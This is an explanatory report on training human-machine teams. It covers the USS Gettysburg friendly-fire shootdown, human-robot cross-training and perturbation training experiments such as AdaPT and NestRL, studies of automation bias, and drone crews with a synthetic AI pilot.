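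A military lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice something wrong, when friendly markings appeared on a track the group had taken for a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the staff's battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire.

### What the crew and the system held to be true

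The watch team on the Gettysburg shared a picture of the situation that was wrong. They believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about the IFF fault. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable to conclude that a fast object that gave no friendly reply on a night of missile attacks was probably a missile.

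The system showed the jets as unknown, and people judged them to be missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF had been showing out-of-date returns, leaving out replies in the encrypted military mode, and failing to match replies to tracks from the network that ships use to share radar data. To an operator, a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose reply the system had lost.

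Better information was available elsewhere. The investigation found "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives possible examples in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He says one operator on the Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software. He also says somebody on the carrier radioed that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its findings and does not name his sources, so these details are less certain than the rest.

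This case counts against part of the contrast between the Army and the Navy. People on the Gettysburg made the decision to fire, as Navy practice intends, but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Having several people identify a track gives little protection if they all depend on the same faulty IFF.

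One shootdown cannot show that Navy crews trust their equipment as much as Patriot crews did. More than 30 of the Navy's surface ships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the Houthis had tried to attack naval forces more than 200 times. Comparing the two services properly would require a count of the friendly aircraft that crews identified correctly under these conditions.

### What training could have prevented

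Practice could not have repaired the IFF. A Navy official told reporters that the fault involved ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis. Eyer claims that the Gettysburg received software with serious faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew. If he is right, the same thing happened as with Patriot, whose crews never learned of the misclassifications that testers had seen. But several sailors told investigators that IFF had often failed during the deployment, so the crew could have prepared for its failure without knowing the cause.

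Training could also do little about fatigue. WHRO reports that some people in the combat information center had been on duty for more than nine hours. More rest would have required more people or a different schedule, and the Navy had about 18,000 unfilled posts at sea when it released the findings.

Training could have done more to improve the crew's poor understanding of the plan. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day exercise for the whole strike group to two days. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Its crew had no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. One strike group official said of the short exercise, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". With more time, the crews could have rehearsed a return under attack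 with IFF switched off, which would have been a form of perturbation training.

The change of watch is a simpler problem. Procedural training is well suited to teaching a fixed handover, in which the outgoing team reports the state of IFF and Link 16 and the incoming team repeats it back. This handover would have corrected one false belief before anyone had to make a quick decision.

It is less clear that more training would have got people to speak up. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. They failed to give what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means challenging a mistaken colleague and persisting until the colleague responds. According to the investigation, the Navy had already trained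 and certified them in forceful backup, which is close to what TADMUS called supporting behaviour.

The certificate may not have meant much. Eyer writes that the Gettysburg passed its pre-deployment checks with a performance that the Navy would once have failed. The investigation partly supports him, since it found that the people on watch, both on the ship and across the group, were not proficient enough. Another explanation is that sailors had learned to challenge shipmates they knew, but had barely worked with the people on the other ship. TADMUS concentrated on teams in a single combat information center, but some of the people who could have corrected the captain that night were on the carrier. Even if he had clearly told his own team how he read the situation, the people on the carrier might not have heard it.

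Training was most likely to help after the first shot. By then an aircraft under fire had made a radio call, and the Navy already had a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second engagement. Ordering everyone to hold fire takes much less understanding than identifying a doubtful track, and crews can drill it until they do it quickly. Holding fire is risky when real missiles are also on the way, so the drills would have to include that situation. Even a fast response would probably have come too late for the first jet, but the shout of "abort" shows that one person could still stop an attack.

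## A person and a robot that swap roles in training

The reformers of Patriot and Aegis training wanted better exercises, but only the people would have learned from them. For a person and a machine to train by swapping roles, the machine must be able to learn too. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) describes software that lets an industrial robot learn this way, and a test of the software with people at MIT.

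In Nikolaidis and Shah's task, a person puts screws into three positions on a workbench and a robot drills each one. Even in this simple task, some people liked to place all the screws before the robot drilled any, while others wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next. A robot tuned to one worker would get in another's way, so Nikolaidis and Shah wanted each new human-robot pair to develop its own shared mental model. They cite research in which human teams with similar mental models outperformed teams whose models were more accurate but less alike.

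### How the robot represents the two roles

The robot's knowledge is represented as a Markov decision process, a standard model for tasks in which actions have uncertain results. The states are the possible arrangements of the workbench, such as "screw A placed, nothing drilled". The actions are what the robot can do, such as drill a particular screw or wait. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the bench goes from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a. The reward R(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s.

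The uncertainty in this model comes from the person, whereas in many such models it comes from the physical world, for example from a wheel that slips. If the robot drills screw A, the next state depends on whether the person meanwhile places B or C, so the transition probabilities also represent the robot's expectations of the person. The robot's own role is its policy, which assigns one action to every state.

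The software calculates the policy by value iteration. It scores each action by adding the immediate reward to 0.9 times the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. It repeats this until the values settle, then picks the highest-scoring action in each state. The robot's expectations of the person therefore affect its choices.

### The forward phase and the rotation phase

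Each round of training has two phases, both in a simulator. In the forward phase, the person and robot have the same roles as in the real job. The person places screws, the robot drills according to its current policy, and the software counts the person's actions in each state. The designer also enters made-up earlier observations, called prior counts, so that the robot starts with some expectation of what the person will do.

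Suppose the bench is empty and the person might begin with screw A or screw C. With prior counts of 5 and 5, each choice has a probability of 0.5. If the person then begins with A five times, the counts become 10 and 5, and the probability of A rises to 10/15, or about 0.67. A designer more confident in the starting model might enter prior counts of 50 and 50, and the same five observations would raise the probability of A only to about 0.52.

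In the rotation phase they swap roles. The person drills and the robot places the screws, drawing each placement at random from its current probabilities. Each time the person takes an action in the robot's place, the software adds a constant r to the reward for that action in that state:

R(s, a) → R(s, a) + r

For example, suppose that with screw A in place, waiting has a reward of 2 and drilling has a reward of 0. Ignoring the value of later states, the person would have to drill at that point three times before drilling had the higher reward if r were 1, but only once if r were 5. Nikolaidis and Shah say that r has to be large compared with the starting rewards, or the person's actions will not change the policy. They offer this rule as an example, not as the best one.

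The person can also learn from the swap. Someone who always begins with A but sees the robot begin with C half the time can tell that the robot has not picked up the habit. A person who takes over the drilling may also learn what the driller has to wait for.

The robot learns what a person does but not why. If someone drills A early to get it out of the way, the software records only the drilling. Other methods try to infer the goal behind an action.

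### Measuring whether the two models converge

If the training works, the robot should become less uncertain about what the person will do next. Nikolaidis and Shah measured this with the entropy rate:

H = − Σ μ(s) Σ T(s, π(s), s′) log₂ T(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is the robot's action in state s. The inner sum, over the possible next states s′, is the uncertainty about what the person will do in state s. It is zero if the person always does the same thing and highest if every choice is equally likely. The outer sum averages this over all states, with a larger weight μ(s) for states that come up more often. In the example with screws A and C, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, and has fallen to about 0.92 bits by the time A has a probability of 0.67.

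A robot can have low entropy and still be wrong. If it strongly expects A, it has almost no uncertainty, even if the person has just decided to switch to C.

The entropy rate reflects whether the robot has learned its own job as well as how well it can predict the person's actions, as Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*. The calculation covers only the states on the person's preferred route through the task. If the person wants each screw drilled at once but the robot still waits, the bench never reaches the state "A drilled, B placed". The robot gets no observations in that state, so its uncertainty about it stays the same.

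Nikolaidis and Shah also measured similarity directly. After training, each person went through the task on a screen. For each arrangement of the bench, they chose what they would place and what the robot should drill. The score was the share of drilling choices that matched the robot's policy.

### The experiment with 36 people

Each of the 36 participants first described, aloud and in writing, how they preferred to do the job. The experimenters then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly differed from this preference, and randomly assigned each person to one of two kinds of training. One group swapped roles with the robot. The other group placed screws throughout and scored every robot action as good, neutral or bad, a common way for people to train a robot by reinforcement learning. After three rounds in the simulator, everybody did the task with a real robot arm called Abbie.

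| Measure | Group that swapped roles | Group that scored the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the person's and robot's plans for drilling (1 = identical) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time with person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
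| Abbie acted exactly according to my preference in the real task (1 to 5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, the entropy rate also fell further in the group that swapped roles.

People usually quote the experiment as finding 71% more concurrent motion and 41% less human idle time. The averages support the 71%, but the 41% is a mistake. Human idle time averaged 10.17 seconds in the scoring group and 7.19 seconds in the group that swapped roles, which is 29% less and still a large effect. The 41% is how much longer the scoring group idled than the group that swapped roles.

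The timings also come from only 20 of the 36 people, those who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. Nikolaidis and Shah had good reason to exclude the others, since someone who prefers to place all the screws first will wait longer whatever the robot does. An analyst who did not know which group anyone belonged to timed the concurrent motion and the human idle time. The experimenters did not compare how long the whole job took, so the results only concern how smoothly the work went.

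The higher trust was partly deserved, because the robot in the role-swapping group did more of what people wanted. Testing whether people had learned *when* to trust it would require a robot that sometimes made mistakes, so that the experimenters could see who noticed.

The groups did not differ significantly on whether they and Abbie "were working towards mutually agreed upon goals", perhaps because everyone took the goal of getting three screws drilled for granted. The robot had to learn preferences about how to reach that goal, so the experiment is better evidence about sharing a plan than about sharing a goal.

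An earlier study, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012), also compared cross-training with training by reward and found similar advantages in a virtual environment.

### Whether swapping roles made the difference

Nikolaidis and Shah call their results the first evidence that a person and a robot work together better when they switch roles in training. But they compared two packages that differed in several ways.

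The most important difference is what the robot had to learn from. During the rotation phase, the person shows the robot what to drill and when, which the paper acknowledges resembles learning from demonstration. If the robot can drill any of three screws or wait, a bad score for waiting still leaves three options, while a demonstration shows which one the person wants. The robot might therefore have done just as well if people had shown it the drilling job without ever seeing it do their job.

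The robots also learned differently: the role-swapping group's robot planned with a model of the person, while the other robot used Sarsa(λ), which has no such model and directly adjusts its estimates of each action's value. Swapping roles took slightly longer than scoring, though the experimenters could not measure training time reliably.

In the grid-world simulations of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), demonstrations carried a lot of information at first and then levelled off, after which asking people to compare two courses of action became more useful. Three rounds of training is early, so demonstrations should be at their most useful. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons narrows down the possible rewards more than demonstrations do, because people can compare any two courses of action,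 even ones that start from different situations. Both papers study other tasks, and neither tests the good, neutral and bad scores that Nikolaidis and Shah used, so this evidence is indirect.

Shah has a different explanation. She told MIT News that scoring is one-way, whereas a person who switches roles learns what the robot can do and is likely to do, and that "it is adaptation on the person's side" that improves the team. People can adapt quickly through practice. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants who shared control of a robotic hand cut their average completion time from 306 to 235 seconds over three trials, with most of the gain by the second. But both groups in the screw experiment had three rounds of practice, so that kind of learning would not explain why one group did better.

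The details of the screw experiment suggest that the robot changed more than the people did. It started with a policy that clashed with each person's preference, and 28 of the 36 people kept their preference to the end. For them, a close match after training has to come mainly from a change in the robot. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues also describe two cases where scoring failed. One person's robot learned to drill the first screw at the right moment, but then waited until all the others were in place. Another person waited for the robot to drill, gave up and placed all the screws alone. Much of the idle time in the scoring group may have come from cases like these.

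So the better explanation is probably that the robot got better information. The person's learning may also have helped, especially by making them more confident. Some people in the scoring group stood back while the real robot was moving, although the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they felt comfortable close to it.

The journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), again reports an advantage over standard reinforcement learning. Its abstract doesn't mention a group that gave demonstrations without swapping roles, which is the comparison needed here. People in such a group could do the drilling while a fixed script placed the screws. The robot would still get demonstrations, but the people wouldn't see how it would do their job. Another group could swap roles with a robot that learned only from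 scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends that evaluations separate the robot's competence from the team's and identify gains that come from changes in human behaviour, neither of which the 2013 experiment did.

Swapping roles during real work, rather than in training, may do harm. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people playing chess with an AI could change who did what during the game, and their moves tended to be worse after a change. They described having to think about both the position and who should handle it while under time pressure. However, they may have switched when the position was already getting difficult, so the switch may not have caused the worse moves.

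### When the person changes strategy

A robot that has learned one person's routine is in some ways like a Patriot crew that has learned its drills. Nikolaidis found in his master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (2014), that the learned policies were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training.

One woman in the screw experiment trained with the order C-B-A, then switched to A-B-C with the real robot without noticing, and the entropy rate rose sharply. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues suggest using such a rise as a warning, so that the robot slows down or keeps further away when a person stops behaving as expected. They had only six cases of changed or inconsistent behaviour, too few for a statistical test, and in one of them the entropy rate barely changed because the robot had never learned to drill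 on time.

Another approach is to prepare the robot for several kinds of person. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) sorted recorded demonstrations into types with similar action sequences and estimated a reward function for each type. The robot treats a new partner's type as unknown and updates its estimate as it watches. The partner does not need to have trained the robot. In a later test with 30 people, reported in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, 2015), participants agreed more strongly that a robot using this method anticipated their actions.

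### Robots that lead as well as follow

In the screw experiment, the robot was meant to adopt the person's preference. Nikolaidis later worked on robots that also try to change what the person does, a two-way process he calls mutual adaptation.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) sets out the model of the person. A person and a robot carrying a table must turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. If they disagree on the direction, the person may give in. The model represents the chance of this by a number α between 0 and 1, called adaptability. Someone with an α of 0 never gives in, and someone with an α of 1 almost always gives in at once. The model assumes that people judge the robot's intention from only its last few moves.

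The robot cannot observe α, but it can estimate it by holding its course when the person disagrees. A person with an α of 0.5 has an 88% chance of switching within three steps of disagreement. If the person is still pushing the other way after three steps, α is probably lower than 0.5, and the robot may do better to give way. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, 2017) applied this to a robot that a person and software steer together. The robot guided adaptable people towards a more effective strategy and went along with stubborn ones to keep their trust. Teams performed better than when the robot strictly followed people's preferences, and trust remained high. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot that never gave way would do best on the task by definition, but people trusted it less.

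This assumes that the robot's strategy is better. The designer decides what counts as better when writing the reward function, and if that function is wrong, the robot will mislead the most adaptable people the most. A person may also give in without agreeing that the robot's strategy is better, so the two may turn the table the same way and still have different goals.

### Adaptation in recent research

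There is still little research on adaptation in both directions. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in seven. Another 23 had no adaptation in their design, and only 11 observed people for more than one episode. They chose the works to cover the range of methods, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. They also found that researchers measure passing states such as engagement far more often than slow-changing properties such as shared mental models, which makes the research less useful for training.

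Some newer experiments show more clearly which part of a robot's adaptation helps. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people did a painting task with four versions of a robot, seven rounds with each. One version adapted both its use of space and its timing, one adapted only its use of space, one adapted only its timing, and one did not adapt. Adapting the use of space reduced the measured spatial cost, and adapting the timing reduced the temporal cost. People preferred the versions that adapted their use of space and were more likely to describe teamwork with them as fluent. A similar four-way design, varying role-swapping and demonstrations, would have been ideal for studying cross-training.

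A person and a robot can also adapt to each other within a single movement. In *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026), the two position an object together, and the robot adjusts the duration of its movement to fit the person. The robot uses Fitts' law, which relates movement time to distance and required precision, and re-estimates the law's parameters from how the person moves. The pair settled into a stable pattern and could move faster, but the method still needs thorough tests with people.

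A person and a robot that train together may learn to work well only with each other. The screw experiment could not reveal this risk because each person worked only with the robot he or she had trained. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) examines it in Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers use to test coordination. Two players who cannot talk have to make one of three salads, with each supplying an ingredient. When pairs of software agents learned together, they succeeded every time with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other pairs. Even agents from different pairs that had settled on the same salad often failed together, apparently because each pair had developed its own private signals.

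NestRL avoids this by training agents in stages. It starts with simple agents that each stick to a fixed way of playing. A second set of agents learns to cooperate with them, mostly by waiting to see which salad the partner has chosen. The researchers then freeze this second set and train the final agent with it. Because these partners tend to wait, the final agent learns to commit to a salad first, and because they no longer change, the two sides cannot develop private signals together. The final agent succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with partners that had a fixed way of playing. This comparison favours NestRL somewhat, because the new partners were produced by the same procedure as its training partners.

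The better test was with 25 people, who delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, a rival method trained against fixed partners. Results with NestRL improved over a round of five games, while those with PACE stayed flat. People also felt less hurried with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. However, they played only ten games with each agent, and it hardly mattered to them which salad they made, whereas a worker who cares about the order in which screws go in may be less willing to follow a partner that tends to go first.

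## Training with planned disruptions

NestRL makes a software agent more flexible by varying its partners, whereas perturbation training usually keeps the same team and varies the conditions in which it works. *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared perturbation training with procedural training and cross-training in all-human teams, so its results show what the method can do without a machine on the team.

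### The experiment with all-human drone crews

Gorman and colleagues divided 26 teams among the three kinds of training and had each team fly a simulated drone on nine missions. In the perturbation group, they restricted how team members could interact while the team was still learning the task. For instance, if an instructor cuts the link between the pilot and the photographer, the two have to send their messages through the navigator.

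Three of the nine missions tested how well the teams adapted to new situations. The perturbation-trained teams performed significantly better than both other groups in two of these, and the cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third. The procedurally trained teams adapted the least.

In the experiment, cross-training significantly increased what team members knew about each other's work, yet cross-trained teams did worse than perturbation-trained teams in two of the three tests. That fits Cooke's view that a team's skill lies mainly in how its members interact. But each group had only eight or nine teams, so one unusual team could have moved an average noticeably. Cross-trained teams also did well in one test, which suggests that knowing a colleague's job helps with some surprises.

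### Why disruption might help

A crew that always practises with everything working can settle into a single sequence. The navigator names the next target, the pilot sets the height and speed, and the photographer takes the picture. Each message is the cue for the next, so if one doesn't arrive, the sequence stalls, and nobody has practised another way of restarting it.

When a crew trains with disruptions, it repeatedly has to notice that a message is missing, find out who has the information and agree on another way to send it. This practice may help the crew restore coordination whichever link fails. The Association for Psychological Science's *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges* describes such training as "jostling" a team into new patterns.

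Gorman and colleagues think perturbation training helps because it makes coordination in training as varied as the job will require. If so, a crew whose working conditions hardly change would gain little. A crew that has practised with broken radio links might also be no better at noticing an error on its map, which calls for a different skill.

*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports related evidence from another experiment with drone crews. Some people came back for a second session with their old teammates, and others joined new ones. The mixed teams adapted better to "roadblocks", unexpected changes that the experimenters introduced. Perhaps having to work with new people had already broken up their habits. Everyone in the mixed teams had already learned the same task, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar colleagues are an advantage in general.

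### A firefighting task for a person and a robot

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, designed a form of perturbation training in which the robot learns too. They argue that cross-training becomes impractical when a team is large or its roles are very different, because everyone has to learn so many jobs. In perturbation training, team members practise only their own job.

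In the firefighting task, a person and a robot put out fires in five neighbouring houses. Each fire has an intensity from 0 (no fire) to 4 (the house has burned down). At every step, each teammate chooses a fire to fight or waits. A fire usually drops by three levels when both teammates fight it, and by one when they fight different fires. Working together is therefore the quickest way to reduce a large fire, while splitting up can put out two small ones at once. Five houses with five levels each give 3,125 possible states, compared with 27 in the screw task.

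The disruptions were changes in the weather. At wind level w, a level-3 fire has a (10w + 10)% chance of spreading at each step. At dryness level d, a level-3 fire has a (10d + 10)% chance of destroying its house in the next step. Teams practised first with neither, then with wind at 6, which gave a 70% chance of spreading, and then with dryness at 6, which gave a 70% chance of destruction. Teams cannot leave a large fire for later in dry weather, and they also have to consider the houses next door when it is windy.

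### How the robot reuses what it has practised

The robot's software, Adaptive Perturbation Training (AdaPT), uses a Markov decision process, as the cross-training robot did, but it learns a value for each pair of human and robot actions. Q(s, h, a) is its estimate of the total reward the team will get if, in state s, the person takes action h, the robot takes action a, and both act as well as possible afterwards. The rewards are negative. The team loses 10 points at each step, plus a penalty for the fires still burning, and 100 points at the end for each house that has burned down.

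The robot saves a separate table of these values for each kind of weather it practises. When new weather arrives, it tries out the saved tables in simulation:

1. It copies the saved tables and gives each one a weight W of zero.
2. It picks a table at random for the next simulated run. The chance of picking table i is proportional to exp(τWᵢ). Because τ starts at zero, every table has the same chance at first.
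3. It plays through the run, mostly choosing the pair of actions with the highest value in that table. One time in ten, it tries a random pair.
4. After each step, it corrects the values in *all* the tables, including those it did not pick.
5. At the end of the run, it sets the chosen table's weight to the average reward from all the runs that used that table. It then raises τ slightly.
6. After the last run, it takes the table with the highest weight and uses it with the person.

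Raising τ makes the software favour the tables that have done well. If two tables have averaged −200 and −220 and τ is 0.1, the software picks the better one about 88% of the time.

The correction in step 4 follows a standard rule called Q-learning:

Q(s, h, a) → (1 − α) Q(s, h, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, h′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all pairs of actions available in that state. The fire task used α = 0.05 and γ = 1. Suppose a pair of actions has a value of −200 in a table. In simulation, the reward for the step is −40 and the best value available afterwards is −120, for a total of −160. The software moves the old value 5% of the way from −200 to −160, which gives −198.

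An older method, Policy Reuse in Q-learning, starts a new table for each new task and uses past experience only to guide the search, while AdaPT starts from values that are already roughly right. In simulations without people, AdaPT beat the older method and plain Q-learning on most of the fire tests. Speed also matters when a person is waiting for the robot to act. AdaPT took 0.6 seconds for 2,000 runs, while a variant of the older method that used a neural network to find the most similar past task took between 1.6 and 78 seconds. On a second task, in which two agents crossed a grid collecting tokens, this variant scored about as well as AdaPT but was again slower.

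Between practice rounds with a person, the robot ran 200,000 more simulations while the person filled in a questionnaire. In the live rounds, the two took turns starting the discussion before each step. Whoever started it could propose actions for both or just announce one. The robot rejected the person's proposal only if it had an alternative that scored better by a set margin.

### Results with people

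Ramakrishnan and colleagues randomly assigned 36 people to three groups, all working with a simulated robot. One group practised in all three kinds of weather with an AdaPT robot. A second group had the same practice with a plain Q-learning robot, which kept a single table and overwrote it as the weather changed. The third group, the procedural group, practised six times in calm, damp weather, also with a plain Q-learning robot. Every team then took three tests. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups' training were equally good.

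| Test | AdaPT compared with the single-table robot after the same practice | AdaPT compared with procedural training |
|---|---|---|
| No wind or dryness, new starting fires | AdaPT better (p = 0.0037) | No significant difference |
| Wind 2, dryness 9 | No significant difference | AdaPT better (p = 0.0045) |
| Wind 9, dryness 2 | AdaPT better (p = 0.0491) | AdaPT higher on average, not significant |

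People in the AdaPT group also agreed more strongly than those in the procedural group that their team adapted well and that the robot made useful suggestions.

The comparison with the single-table robot shows that how the robot learns matters. People in both groups had practised the same disruptions, but their practice did not make up for a robot that learned less well.

What the *people* gained from the disruptions is less clear. The procedural group practised in only one kind of weather, but so did its robot, which also lacked AdaPT. Researchers could separate these effects by pairing people who had practised only in calm weather with a robot that had practised in all three kinds. Without that group, the robot's experience could explain the whole advantage.

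The results are also weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than they seem. The AdaPT teams clearly beat the procedural teams only in the very dry test, and their last practice session had been dry too. Teams also received approximate information about the wind and dryness, so nobody had to discover that conditions had changed. On the Gettysburg, by contrast, much of the difficulty was realising that IFF had failed.

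Another 12 people trained with AdaPT in the simulator, then took the same tests with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Lights under cups represented the fires, and the teammates talked and pressed buttons to put them out. Average scores were higher than with the simulated robot in all three tests, though not significantly. This is encouraging for training in simulators, but the task mostly involved choosing the right fire, so people didn't much need to get used to how the robot moved. Because everyone in this group trained with AdaPT, the trial also doesn't show whether another kind of training would have worked as well.

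### When a fixed routine is safer

Rote drills left the Patriot crews unprepared when a standard response was wrong, but routines have advantages in an emergency. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more startled by simulated in-flight events also processed information more slowly. Startled people may therefore be least able to work out a new plan when they need one. This correlation does not show that a drilled response would have worked better.

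A fixed routine is probably best when there is very little time and the right action is the same whatever has gone wrong. Holding fire after a friendly aircraft calls for help nearly meets both conditions. A routine also lets people elsewhere predict what a team will do without asking. A routine is poorly suited to deciding whether a silent aircraft is hostile, because that judgement depends on which equipment is working. Crews could drill the first few seconds of a response and then practise varied versions of what follows.

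Adding disruptions does not have to make a course longer. Gorman and colleagues' teams all flew nine missions, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues' teams all had six rounds of practice. But disruptions leave less time to repeat the ordinary task. In the fire experiment, the procedural group practised in calm, damp weather six times and the perturbation groups only twice. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that human teams with procedural training usually do better on the task they have repeated.

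The AdaPT teams showed no significant loss of this kind, probably because their robot still had its table for calm weather. Teams whose robot had only one table did significantly worse than the AdaPT teams in calm weather. People do not overwrite their memories as completely as the single-table robot did, but they cannot save a perfect copy of a skill either, so a crew that trains with many disruptions may still need regular practice at the standard task.

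Instructors also have to keep inventing new disruptions, because, as Hawley and Mares warn, trainees soon recognise the old ones.

### Whether practice carries over to new faults

No course can include every fault, so the value of this training depends heavily on whether practising with some faults helps people cope with others. Recent research on people using automation has only partly answered this question.

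The closest evidence comes from driving. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments, with 60 drivers each, on systems that keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. One experiment varied what the training covered. The other varied whether the training used video or a real car, and whether drivers watched or practised. After training, all the drivers used a simulator, where they met situations the systems could not handle reliably.

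Every kind of training made drivers' knowledge more accurate, but none led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off. This suggests that drivers can know a system's limits and still fail to act on them. Training in a car may have helped most in situations like those in the training, and video may have helped across a wider range, but Zhang and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. All the drivers had some training, so the experiments did not test how untrained drivers would have done.

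*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar problem among doctors in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. Those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have made them more careful, since the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

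How people begin their practice may also matter. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied people learning an unfamiliar logistics game with an AI partner. Those who had early guidance on how to use the partner worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and their teams tended to score higher. Timing was especially important in using the partner, whose help mattered most at high-stakes moments. This supports teaching people the basics before introducing disruptions, although the experiment did not test practice with faults.

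Some educators already want to put planned faults into courses. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) proposes "engineered failure encounters" for engineers who work with AI agents, partly to stop them relying on the agents too much. The paper calls the expected benefits "design intentions with empirical warrant, not demonstrated effects". Whether the training carries over to unfamiliar faults is an urgent question for these engineers, because an update can give an agent new faults soon after the course ends.

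## Drone crews with a simulated AI pilot

The drone simulator in which Gorman and colleagues trained all-human crews comes from Nancy Cooke's research group in Arizona. The group later gave the pilot's job to software, and then to a person pretending to be software. The researchers wanted to know whether people who work with a machine pick up its way of communicating, and whether trainers can use this to teach good habits.

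### How the crew photographs a target

The crew again consists of a navigator, a pilot and a photographer. The navigator knows how fast and how high the drone may fly at each point. The camera works only if its settings match the drone's speed and height. Each crew member sees some information that the others lack, and in most of these experiments they can communicate only by text chat.

The crew goes through a loop of information, negotiation and feedback at every target. For example, the navigator tells the pilot that the next target is H-area and that the airspeed there must stay between 50 and 200. The photographer needs the drone above 3,000 feet, so the photographer and pilot agree on a height and speed that suit the camera and stay within the limits. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough to move on. A mission lasts 40 minutes and usually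 has at least 11 targets, so a crew that waits a minute at each one for a missing number loses more than a quarter of its time.

The researchers score how quickly a crew deals with each target and call this score target processing efficiency. The score starts at 1,000. The crew loses one point for every second it spends within range and another 200 if it misses the photo.

### A software pilot that seldom offered information

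The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for programs that imitate human memory and reasoning. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten teams that had this pilot with ten whose pilot was a human beginner and ten whose pilot was an experienced experimenter. The experimenter followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right moment. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

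In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, the software scored 889 out of 1,000 for piloting, while the human beginners averaged about 765. With human teammates, the software averaged only 608. Technical trouble may explain part of the drop, since the software stopped communicating altogether in four missions. It also had difficulty with ordinary writing, so the researchers gave its teammates sample messages to imitate and warned them that it would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area".

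The pilot's timing was also poor. Cooke's talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* (2019) includes a chat log in which the navigator names the next waypoint and the pilot sends nothing for more than 100 seconds. The pilot then asks for one detail about a different waypoint and, 11 seconds later, asks where to go after the waypoint the navigator had named.

| Average result | Software pilot | Human beginner | Experimenter |
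|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates per mission, whole team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, then 5.8 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 17.9, then 12.7 |

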